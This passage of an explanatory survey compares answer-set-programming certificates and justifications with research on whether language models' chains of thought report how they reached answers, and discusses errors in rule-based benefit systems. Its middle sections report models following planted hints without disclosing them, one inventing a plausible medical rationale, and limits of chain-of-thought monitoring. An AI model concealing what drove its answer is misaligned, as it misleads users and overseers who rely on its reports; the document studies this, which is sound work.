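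The checker reads the program and this two-line log. For each line, it assumes the opposite and takes only forced steps, where all but one part of a constraint is settled and the last part must follow. If this leads to a violation, the line is correct and the checker can use it from then on. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it never guesses.

ASP solvers also need steps that SAT solvers do not. One kind of log entry records the requirement that a true statement have at least one rule whose conditions all hold. This requirement does not exclude circular support. If s and t rest only on each other, each still has a rule whose conditions hold when both are true. The solver therefore also logs the loop {s, t}. The checker looks for a rule that derives s or t from something outside the loop, finds none, and infers that s is false. Other entries delete constraints the solver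 no longer needs or introduce a new name for a combination of statements.

Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues prove that a program has no answer set exactly when it has an ASP-DRUPE proof of this, and that the proof can be checked in time polynomial in its length. The proof can be enormous, though. If every program without answer sets had a certificate of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. They also sketch a certificate of optimality, which consists of an answer set with cost c and a proof that no answer set has a cost of c − 1 or less.

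The solver wasp can log proofs, but only for programs without "or". In programs with "or", a positive answer also needs a certificate, to show that no smaller set satisfies the rules. *ASP-QRAT* (Chew, de Colnet and Szeider, 2024) proposes a proof system for both positive and negative answers. The system translates the program into a logic that can express "for all" and "there exists" over true-or-false variables, and it can reproduce any ASP-DRUPE proof with at most polynomial growth.

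### Certificates from a working solver

No widely used ASP solver wrote certificates in its normal mode until November 2026, when Tobias Philipp, one of the designers of ASP-DRUPE, presented a version of clingo that does. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes certificates that a set is an answer set, that no answer set exists, and that an answer set is optimal. Each log entry lists, in order, the constraints that force each move, so the checker does not have to look for them. In the roster example, the entry "Carla works" would list constraints 1 and 2.

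Two separate programs check these certificates. AI agents wrote both, along with machine-checked proofs that any claim the checker accepts is true. Philipp ran clingo 16,015 times on about 3,400 ground programs with 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the format did not support the settings. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs. With default settings, 3,521 of 3,530 runs produced accepted proofs. Philipp estimates that writing proofs takes about 1.16 times the solving time.

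The work also uncovered errors in clasp, clingo's solver. For one kind of choice rule, clasp reported that a program with two answer sets had none. The same defect made it report a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Clingo's grounder avoids the pattern that triggers the error, so it affected only ground programs that people wrote by hand or produced with other tools. The maintainers fixed it within three days of Philipp's report. A checker would have rejected the certificate, but a user relying on clasp's output alone could not have noticed the error.

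Unverified checkers can be wrong too. Philipp found that lrat-check, a checker for SAT proofs, accepts some logs that derive a contradiction without justification, so his own checkers come with proofs of correctness. Users still have to trust the compilers, the code that reads the input file, and the specification that defines an answer set.

They also have to trust the grounder, because the certificates concern the ground program. If the grounder drops a rule about allergies, the checker will confirm an answer that is correct for the program without that rule. Van Caudenberg and colleagues call this the trust gap and have built a prototype that closes it for a fragment of classical first-order logic, though not for ASP. Their grounder logs each replacement and simplification, and a checker replays them. In most cases checking added no more than two or three times the grounding time, but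 the checker ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 instances that the grounder completed.

Grounding aside, no certificate can show that a program models the intended problem. *PBLean* (2026), which brings a related kind of certificate into a proof assistant, notes this limit for proofs of unsatisfiability. A certificate for `give(ana)` would pass even if somebody had forgotten to enter Ana's allergy.

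Certificates also make poor explanations. Philipp's tests on SAT solvers included proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, and an employee who asks why there is no roster cannot use such a log. Eiter and colleagues give the example of colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ. With three colours this is impossible if four of the points are all neighbours of one another, and pointing out those four would immediately explain the failure. Nobody yet knows how to extract such an insight automatically. A more modest approach, finding a minimal group of rules that cannot all hold at once, has worked in product configuration, where such a group translates easily into an explanation. For optimal solutions, the survey found no dedicated explanation method, so users have to ask why no better solution exists.

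### A billion explanations for one conclusion

When there is an answer set to explain, the difficulty may be too many explanations. Cabalar and Muñiz show this with a grim example. A captain and two riflemen stand on each of a row of hills. When the captain signals, both riflemen fire, and the captain on the next hill signals on hearing a shot. A prisoner stands on the last hill. The program has one fact, that the first captain signals, and four rules for each hill:

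```
signal(1).
fire_a(1) :- signal(1).
fire_b(1) :- signal(1).
signal(2) :- fire_a(1).
signal(2) :- fire_b(1).
```

The rules for later hills follow the same pattern, and the signal after the last hill stands for the prisoner's death. The program has no negation and nothing to guess, so it has exactly one answer set. But each signal after the first has two possible explanations, one for each rifleman, so with n hills the whole answer set has 2^n explanations. Thirty hills need only 121 rules and yield 91 true statements, but the answer set has more than a billion explanations.

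Each of these explanations is valid and easy to check. Suppose a tool prints the one in which rifleman A passes on the signal at every hill. If rifleman A on the seventh hill had held fire, rifleman B's shot would still have carried the signal on, and the chain would have broken there only if both had held fire. But a reader who saw only this explanation might conclude that the prisoner would have lived if rifleman A alone had held fire. An inquiry that relied on it would also blame 30 soldiers and overlook another 30 who did the same thing.

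xclingo can list several explanations or all of them, and programmers can add preferences among them. With s(CASP), the choice may depend on how somebody arranged the file. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023), in *Advancements in xASP, an XAI System for Answer Set Programming*, note that its justifications can change when the rules or their conditions change order. A better summary of the firing squads would state that A or B passed on the signal at each hill. This takes 30 short clauses and covers all billion explanations, much as causal justifications combine alternatives in one expression.

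Producing a single explanation need not take much computation. Eiter and Geibinger (2023), in *Explaining Answer-Set Programs with Abstract Constraint Atoms*, start from a finished answer set and trace a statement back rule by rule. This takes polynomial time if no rule has "or" and all conditions are plain statements.

Conditions on totals and other aggregates complicate justifications because only part of the data may be needed to satisfy them. In an example from Eiter and Geibinger, an employee counts as a top earner after selling more than 10 units in some month and at least 20 in total. If the employee sold 12, 8 and 1 units in three months, the first two months are enough, so a concise justification leaves out the third. This is easy to see with three numbers, but for the very general conditions that Eiter and Geibinger allow, the known method has to solve NP-complete problems repeatedly,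 and they show that the task is hard for a closely related complexity class.

Checking a justification of this general kind is hard as well. For a true statement, the checker must confirm that the cited rules are sufficient, which is a coNP question, and that no smaller selection would do, which is an NP question. The combined task is complete for the class DP. For a false statement, the check is coNP-complete, or DP-complete if the justification must also be as short as possible. These are worst-case results. Eiter and Geibinger expect practical programs to be manageable, but they ran no experiments.

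### What the tools can handle

The theory covers more of the language than the software does. Eiter and colleagues compared eight tools on four features that real applications often need:

| Feature | Tools that accept it |
|---|---|
| Choice rules | DWASP, Ouroboros, UCOREXPLAIN, xASP2, xclingo |
| "Or" in conclusions | DWASP, Ouroboros, xclingo |
| Aggregates | DWASP, xASP2 |
| Weak constraints | DWASP |

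The other three tools, s(CASP), LABAS and spock, accept none of these features. Only DWASP accepts all four, but it is a debugger. It finds rules that keep an expected answer set from appearing, which helps the programmer more than the person on the night shift. Therefore, if a port uses weak constraints to find the best roster, no tool in this table would justify an individual assignment in the program as written.

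Size is another obstacle. Eiter and colleagues warn that reconstructing the reasoning afterwards causes trouble when a program is large or hard to solve. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues had this problem while developing a commercial application. Its decision-making program consisted of modules that users could switch on and off. Each module looked correct by itself, but certain combinations gave unexpected results. Tracking down the interactions took the equivalent of about three weeks of full-time work at a critical stage of the project. The developers considered xclingo, s(CASP), DiscASP and the original xASP, but could use none of them. Depending on the tool, the program was too large to process in an acceptable time, the tool did not support the necessary language features, or its explanations lacked the right kind of information.

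xASP2 was applied to a faulty logic program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which grew to 4,261 rules after grounding. The program should have had one answer set but had two. On a computer with an Intel Core i7 processor and 16 gigabytes of memory, xASP2 took an average of 14.85 seconds to explain a statement that should not have been true. Its explanation graph had 65 nodes, only one of them an assumption, and drew on 30 of the rules and 11 of the facts, so a developer would have much less to search than the whole program.

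Explanations of ten randomly chosen statements took almost exactly as long, averaging 14.79 seconds each, which suggests that most of the time goes into processing the program as a whole. Solvers routinely handle ground programs many times larger than this one, and the experiment does not show how well xASP2 would work on them. The developers also did not measure how much sooner they would have found the fault if they had used the graph.

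## Do language models' explanations report how the answer was reached?

Someone who doubts an ASP justification can look in the program for the rules it cites. A language model has no file of rules to check, so researchers have to experiment on the model to learn whether its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) reports what produced the answer.

Many people who use chains of thought assume that these show how the model reached its answer. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers in the sample, 16 of 42 did.

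### Planting a hint

In the most common experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher can check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that decided the answer. But a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still omit other influences that the researcher doesn't know to look for.

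Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these shifted the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. According to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), models also justified answers that were biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. As *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, results like these rule out a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

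*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. As Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, the main result was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

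Young then ran a version of the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One kind of hint only rearranged the options and added no text that a chain could mention. The other five changed the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases, and Young measured disclosure in these cases in two ways:

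| Hint | Cases | Disclosed, by Claude's judgement | Disclosed, by keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
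| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the middle column, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The right-hand column counts a hint as disclosed if the chain contains a phrase that points to it, such as "the professor believes", and a majority vote of three other models settles unclear cases. A chain that mentions the professor but argues for the same option on other grounds can pass the keyword test and fail Claude's. Such chains probably explain much of the 43-point gap in the professor's row. Young did not have people label a sample by hand, so there is no independent standard for judging which method is more accurate.

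By Claude's judgement, disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. The ranking of models changes with the measure, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by Claude's judgement and first by the other measure, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, far above the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the wording of the hint and on the judge as well as on the model. Even so, Claude judged that about three in ten of the chains whose answers the hint had changed did not disclose reliance on it.

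### What reaches the user

Users often see only the answer and any explanation that comes with it, not the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, ran a keyword search on the chain of thought and the answer in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had followed a hint. The hint was mentioned only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

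The 55.4% overstates concealment, because most of these cases in the models with the highest rates are answers consisting of a single letter. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash's chain of thought correctly stated that the right main bronchus is wider, shorter and more vertical than the left, identified A as the correct option, and noted that the answer key gave C. The model then answered "C". None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, although 93% of its chains did. The prompt had told the models to select exactly one answer, so a bare letter was a reasonable response, and a reader who gets one can see that it came without an explanation.

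The cases with an invented explanation are more worrying. One question was about diabetic patients and urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought supported option B because high blood sugar helps bacteria grow, but the model chose D, the hinted option. In its answer, the model justified D by saying that diabetics pass more urine, which dilutes the minerals that would otherwise encrust the catheter. Young found no trace of this argument in the chain of thought. A nurse reading the answer would see a plausible-sounding physiological mechanism and no sign of the hint. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the more transparent models in the test, mentioning the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 23.7% of its cases.

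Young points out that this comparison covers two generated texts and does not examine the model's internal computation. In the 11.8% of cases where neither text contained a keyword, the hint may have influenced the answer without being mentioned, or the model may have paraphrased it.

### Is silence unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an unmentioned hint does not always prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Treating it as proof would be fair only if everything a network computes could be retold neatly as a sequence of steps. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, and a chain of thought might describe most of the reasoning correctly while omitting one influence.

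The objection has some support from cases in which the hint didn't change the answer. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67 to 76% of cases, and that many models didn't mention the hint even then. They count this omission against the models, but it also means that models often leave out hints they apparently didn't use. An omission is therefore weak evidence that a model used the hint.

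This is a good objection to the label "unfaithful", but it doesn't help someone who relies on the explanation. In the hint experiments, the omitted hint had changed the answer. If an explanation lists ten minor considerations and omits the decisive one, everything it lists may be accurate, but anyone who uses it to predict the next answer will predict wrongly.

The test also requires models that use the planted hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which left few cases to examine. The open-weight models in *Lie to Me* were easier to sway, switching to the suggested option between 20% and 45% of the time, averaged over the six hints.

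### Changing the written reasoning

Other experiments change the chain of thought instead of the question. If a researcher cuts the chain short or inserts a mistake and the answer stays the same, the model did not need that part of the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues used both methods to look for reasoning that a model writes after its answer is settled. They found that the models' answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. They also warned that no single test proves a chain faithful, because each can rule out only one way of being unfaithful.

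In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a stricter test. They took a question that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. The altered step might contain a 7 in place of a 2, or a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. The model could then follow the error to a wrong answer, point out the error and recover, or reach the right answer without mentioning the error.

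Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, produced 21,238 such continuations. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it normally solved 86.5% and followed the error in 3.9% of cases. On MMLU, it normally got 74.8% right and followed 22.3% of the errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it normally scored 57.9% and followed 40.9% of the errors. The model relied on the written steps more when the task was harder for it.

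These three sets differ in more than difficulty, so Jia and Mu also made narrower comparisons. Within MMLU, where every question has four options and the two researchers made the same kinds of alteration, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of the word problems but in 64.5% of the multi-step arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was less accurate on all three sets, followed more errors on each, up to 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard.

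The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two people labelled 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the model had followed the error. In a random sample, however, they put the rate for BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, while the automatic labels put it at 44%. Their rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for the word problems. Whether a model was labelled as ignoring an error or correcting it depended mostly on the instructions given to the automatic judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained for reasoning, did not show the same steady rise and followed only 2.7% of errors on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard.

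Jia and Mu say that they test whether the text affects the answer and leave open whether it describes the computation. A model that ignores an altered step may still have solved the problem internally in the way the original text described. If the model follows the altered step, it has used the text, but it may have used other things too.

### Which steps mattered?

Inserted mistakes are artificial, since models do not normally write them. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step without altering any text. They stopped a model just before a step and let it finish the solution 50 times, then did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is the difference between two probabilities:

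importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it)

In one geometry solution, the model twice checked its work for mistakes, using nearly the same words each time. One check did not change the probability of reaching its final answer, while the other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. A reader could not tell from the wording which check had mattered.

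Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and collected ten solutions to each from small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, with its extended reasoning switched off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They then asked larger language models to find these steps by reading the solutions. The best one did far worse than the precision of the measurements would have allowed.

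Training models to predict which steps were important helped much more with wrong solutions than with correct ones. Du and colleagues had the trained models rank steps by predicted importance and looked at the top 0.5%. In wrong solutions, between 55 and 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the best achievable. In correct solutions, only 8 to 16% were, although 72% was achievable. So even a reader who understands every sentence of a correct solution may be unable to tell which ones produced the result. In an s(CASP) tree, by contrast, every node belongs to the proof that produced the answer.

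Du and colleagues point out that the measure can miss steps the answer depends on. If a model is sure to work out part of a logical formula at some point, the step in which it does so scores zero, because the model would have reached the same answer from the text before it. A score of zero therefore means that the step was predictable, whether or not the answer depended on it.

They also used their measure to test the effect of a hint. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model, this time with extended reasoning, 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether each story's author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step. In most of the rest, the hint had apparently determined the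 answer before the model started reasoning. A chain can therefore pass the disclosure test by mentioning the hint and still contribute nothing to the answer.

### Looking at the activations

Researchers can also compare the explanation with the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes each word. This is the most direct method, because it examines the process that the explanation is supposed to describe. The study of modular addition described earlier used this method. Jia and Mu note that tracing individual computations can distinguish real reasoning from rationalisation, but takes a lot of work for each example.

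A less demanding method is to train a probe, a small program that predicts something from the activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater*, and Young reports their finding that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing. Ye and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), corrupted individual steps in syntactic, logical and arithmetic tasks and tracked how the internal states changed. Young reports that they found a "reasoning horizon" 70 to 85% of the way through a chain, beyond which the text has less and less influence on the answer. Jia and Mu's experiments also suggest that later steps have less influence. Gemma followed 33.5% of the errors placed a quarter of the way through a chain but only 22.5% of those placed three-quarters through, although part of the difference arises because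 fewer steps remained.

Probes can also mislead. One of Jia and Mu's probes predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether Gemma would follow an error, well above the score from always guessing the same answer. But when they changed the activations along a direction that a probe had found, the model's behaviour did not change. They had found information that predicted the behaviour, but not its cause. Another probe appeared to sort continuations into the three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy, but the figure fell to 75% after they corrected mistakes in the labels.

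### When a model has to write things down

There is a strong argument that chains of thought are more informative than the hint experiments suggest. A standard network performs a limited number of computational steps for each word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write out intermediate results and read them back, so its reasoning has to pass through text that people can see.

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals its use of a clue, with questions that the model could answer only by using that clue. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that when a model needed a chain of thought to use the clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language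 Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Du and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

The 2026 experiments on difficulty support the first half of this argument. Gemma and Llama relied more on their written steps in tasks they found hard. Du and colleagues found the same pattern without inserting any mistakes. Nearly every solution to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, contained a consequential step, while solutions to easier problems contained one less often. However, the evidence comes from models with at most nine billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the small reasoning model fits the pattern poorly.

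These experiments do not show that text a model needs will also be an accurate report. A model may need to write something at a certain point even if the words don't describe the computation they support. METR's result is more directly relevant to accuracy, but it concerns whether a monitor can detect the use of a clue, which requires less than a full account of how the model reached its answer.

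The argument also explains why models can leave out simple hints. A model can use the sentence "a professor believes the answer is B" without writing out any steps, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. METR's result is therefore consistent with the 25% that Chen and colleagues reported for Claude. But many of the influences that worry auditors are just as simple. A clinic's language model could favour patients with private insurance on the basis of one word in the record, without any chain of thought, and it could use a patient's age or sex in the same way. A long calculation of a drug dose, on the other hand, might have to appear in the text.

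How difficult a task is also depends on the model, and models improve. The share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onward rose from 25% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 39% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Switching on extended reasoning in the smallest model raised the share from 24% to 61%. A newer model may be able to do a task without writing anything down, even if its predecessor had to write out its reasoning.

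### What developers disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, meaning that people can learn less from the model's reasoning about what it is doing than they could with earlier models. OpenAI also wrote that the model can do far more tasks without any chain of thought. News reports suggested that the model uses a "looped" design, which allows more computation without writing, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

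Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the model's reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its most powerful models.

All three companies publish evidence on legibility, or whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Google DeepMind's measure matches the one Davies and Bearman recommend, an average score on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The other two define and measure legibility differently, so outsiders cannot compare the companies directly. In a report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals.

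A legibility score does not measure faithfulness, which Davies and Bearman treat separately. DeepSeek-R1's account of diluted urine would score well for legibility. Companies disclose less about faithfulness than about legibility. Anthropic publishes scores for "unfaithful thinking", which it still finds in all its recent models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not regularly include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. No company publishes a full set of tests covering hints, altered reasoning and paraphrases. Paraphrase tests show whether a model depends on exact wording that has no special meaning to a reader.

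Most of these results come from the companies' own tests. Outsiders would need the raw chains of thought to repeat the tests, but companies hesitate to release them because competitors could train models on them and because they sometimes contain dangerous information. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified outsiders access, and several developers already gave METR raw chains for a pilot assessment in early 2026. Users of clingo's certificates can run a checker on their own computers without special access.

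### Checking an answer and auditing a system

An explanation can misreport how a model reached its answer and still be a good argument for it, as with the sum of 36 and 58. Suppose a language model recommends penicillin for Ana because a line in her file says a senior doctor prefers it. Its explanation is that she has the infection and no recorded allergy, and that the clinic gives penicillin to such patients. This is unfaithful because it omits the doctor's preference, which led the model to its recommendation. But a nurse can look up the infection, the allergy record and the clinic's rule. If all three are as stated, the recommendation follows from them, however the model reached it.

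An auditor who reads the same explanation will expect the model not to recommend penicillin for Ben, who has the infection and a recorded allergy to the drug. But the model may still recommend penicillin if Ben's file contains the same line about the senior doctor. The explanation that helped the nurse with Ana's case has then misled the auditor about how the model makes its recommendations.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how often correct answers come with unfaithful explanations and wrong answers with faithful ones. Two experts labelled 1,183 chains of thought from four language models, produced in response to questions on logic, facts, mathematics and biology. They judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful. These counts should be treated with caution because the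 experts could only read the text and look for signs such as skipped steps or one-sided selection of evidence, and Du and colleagues found that the text is a poor guide to which steps mattered. The experts would probably have labelled a fluent rationalisation with no gaps as faithful.

The nurse has this advantage only if the explanation contains an argument, which a bare letter does not, and the argument rests on premises the nurse can verify. DeepSeek-R1's argument about catheters doesn't meet the second condition unless the reader knows enough physiology to question it, and how well people spot such errors is a separate question. An explanation can also mislead by leaving out facts. If it mentions Ana's infection and the usefulness of penicillin but not her allergy, it contains no false statement, but a nurse who checks only the statements it contains will miss the one fact that should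 stop the treatment.

Without faithful explanations, an auditor can still use the method of the hint experiments. The auditor submits the same patient's record with and without the line about the senior doctor and checks whether the recommendation changes. This tests the system's behaviour directly and works for any software, but the auditor has to suspect the senior doctor's influence before testing for it. In an ASP program, searching the file for rules that mention a doctor's preference would show whether the program can use one.

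## What if the hand-written knowledge is wrong or incomplete?

Anyone can search an ASP program for the rules it uses, but people have to write those rules and enter the facts. Suppose Ana is allergic to penicillin and nobody has entered this in her record. The clinic's program is then the same two lines as before, and s(CASP) returns the same justification for giving her penicillin. The justification is valid and faithful, and a nurse can read it in seconds, but giving Ana the drug could kill her.

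### Four kinds of fault

Ana's case is one of four ways in which the knowledge in a program can be faulty:

| Fault | Example | What the s(CASP) justification contains |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact | The file lists Omar as allergic to penicillin, but another drug caused his rash | Omar's allergy, as the reason for refusing penicillin |
| A missing fact read as false | Nobody entered Ana's allergy | "There is no evidence that Ana is allergic" |
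| A wrong rule | A rule gives penicillin for flu, a viral infection that it cannot treat | The patient's flu, as the reason for penicillin |
| A missing exception | No rule mentions methotrexate, a drug that penicillin can make more toxic | Nothing about methotrexate |

When a query fails, s(CASP) justifies the refusal by proving the query's negation, so the explanation includes Omar's supposed allergy. Omar can spot the error because he knows what caused the rash, but a doctor who has never met him has no reason to doubt the entry.

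Ana could correct her record too, if somebody reads her the line about missing evidence. But the same line appears for a patient who tested negative last week and for a patient nobody has asked, and a busy nurse may take it as reassurance. A programmer can separate the two cases with ASP's stricter negation, which s(CASP) writes as a minus sign:

```
give(P) :- infection(P), -allergic(P).
ask(P)  :- infection(P), not allergic(P), not -allergic(P).
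```

The program now recommends penicillin only if the file contains a negative result. For Ana it derives `ask(ana)`, which prompts the nurse to find out. But the programmer has to foresee which gaps are dangerous and write a rule for each, because a clinic that required positive evidence on every point would treat almost no one.

Patients are much less able to catch a wrong rule. A patient with flu can confirm having flu, and everything else the patient can check is also correct. Only a reader who knows that penicillin doesn't work against viruses can find the error in the justification.

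A missing exception does not show up in the justification. s(CASP) reports the absence of a fact only if some rule mentions that fact, and no rule here mentions methotrexate. A pharmacist may think of the interaction anyway, but nothing in the justification would prompt them to, and an auditor who reads the whole file will not find it mentioned there either.

### Errors in a working system

A well-documented example of wrong rules is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide who qualifies for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its design is similar to that of an ASP program, though it isn't one, because state programmers translated policy into tables of rules and a separate engine applies them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers had put more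 than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. Another violated Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. Some errors favoured applicants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

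Without the total number of rules, we cannot calculate what share the 900 incorrect ones made up. However, the error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Incorrect rules caused many of the system's errors, but Citron does not say what share.

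Citron adds that people who received a wrong decision could not easily tell whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact had caused it. A justification would have helped them find out. For example, a cancer patient who was told she had been refused because of an income limit could have confirmed her income and then asked a legal aid lawyer where the limit came from.

An explanation would have helped less with exceptions that programmers leave out. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. Citron warns that programmers may be tempted to encode only the three-month limit. If they did, the explanation would cite a real law and the correct number of months, but an applicant who qualified for an exception would not learn from it that the exception existed.

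Some people could not get any decision, even a wrong one. In 2005, Florida's online application had no option for relatives who wanted to claim benefits on behalf of a child, although state law entitled them to do so, and they had no other way to apply. The system never received a query about these families, so it produced no explanation to check.

A stated reason can be obviously wrong. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes a system in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because he had "no foot problems".

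### Do encoders get the law right?

Colorado's programmers were not experts in benefits law, but adding someone with legal training to a team does not always prevent errors. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) studied 15 teams that each turned a short passage of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that advises people about their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The passage concerns debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, among them debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, but only two of the 15 tools did this correctly, one from the nine teams without a law student and one from the six teams with one.

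Several teams thought the passage let people escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair stated this wrong rule in plain English and doubted it, but still kept it. "Yeah, which doesn't seem right," one of them said. "But that seems like what it's saying." Making a rule visible is therefore not always enough to get it corrected, even by the people who wrote it.

The law students said nothing incorrect when they discussed the passage directly, but errors arose as it was turned into code. Their outlines often omitted what should happen to someone with several kinds of debt, and half of the students took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the code was organised and wrote the final design as a series of if-then statements. This gives some support to the claim that explicit rules are easier to check, provided someone who knows the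 law reads them.

The teams wrote ordinary web software in under five hours, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to large commercial projects. But none of the participants recognised the errors in their tools, so more time would not necessarily have led them to fix them.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) describes an experiment in which two groups of four students in Dhaka, after several training sessions, translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal logic that, like ASP, handles rules with exceptions. On five sections encoded without supervision, only 18% of the two groups' rules matched. The figure rose to 37.5% when the researchers also counted rules that differed in form but had the same meaning. On three other sections, where the researchers monitored the work, the figures were 87% and 97%. Those sections may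 have been easier, and both groups may have adopted their monitors' reading of the law. In an earlier experiment on the same Act, three people working alone produced no matching rules, and 17% matched after the researchers tidied up the encodings.

Two encodings can split up a provision differently and still give the same answers, so disagreement is not a direct measure of error. But if they give different answers in the same case, at least one has departed from the law or settled a point that the law leaves open. A state could therefore have two teams encode a statute separately and run both programs on the same cases. This could uncover an exception that one team forgot, which that team's justifications would never reveal. It would miss any mistake that both teams made, such as the student loan trick.

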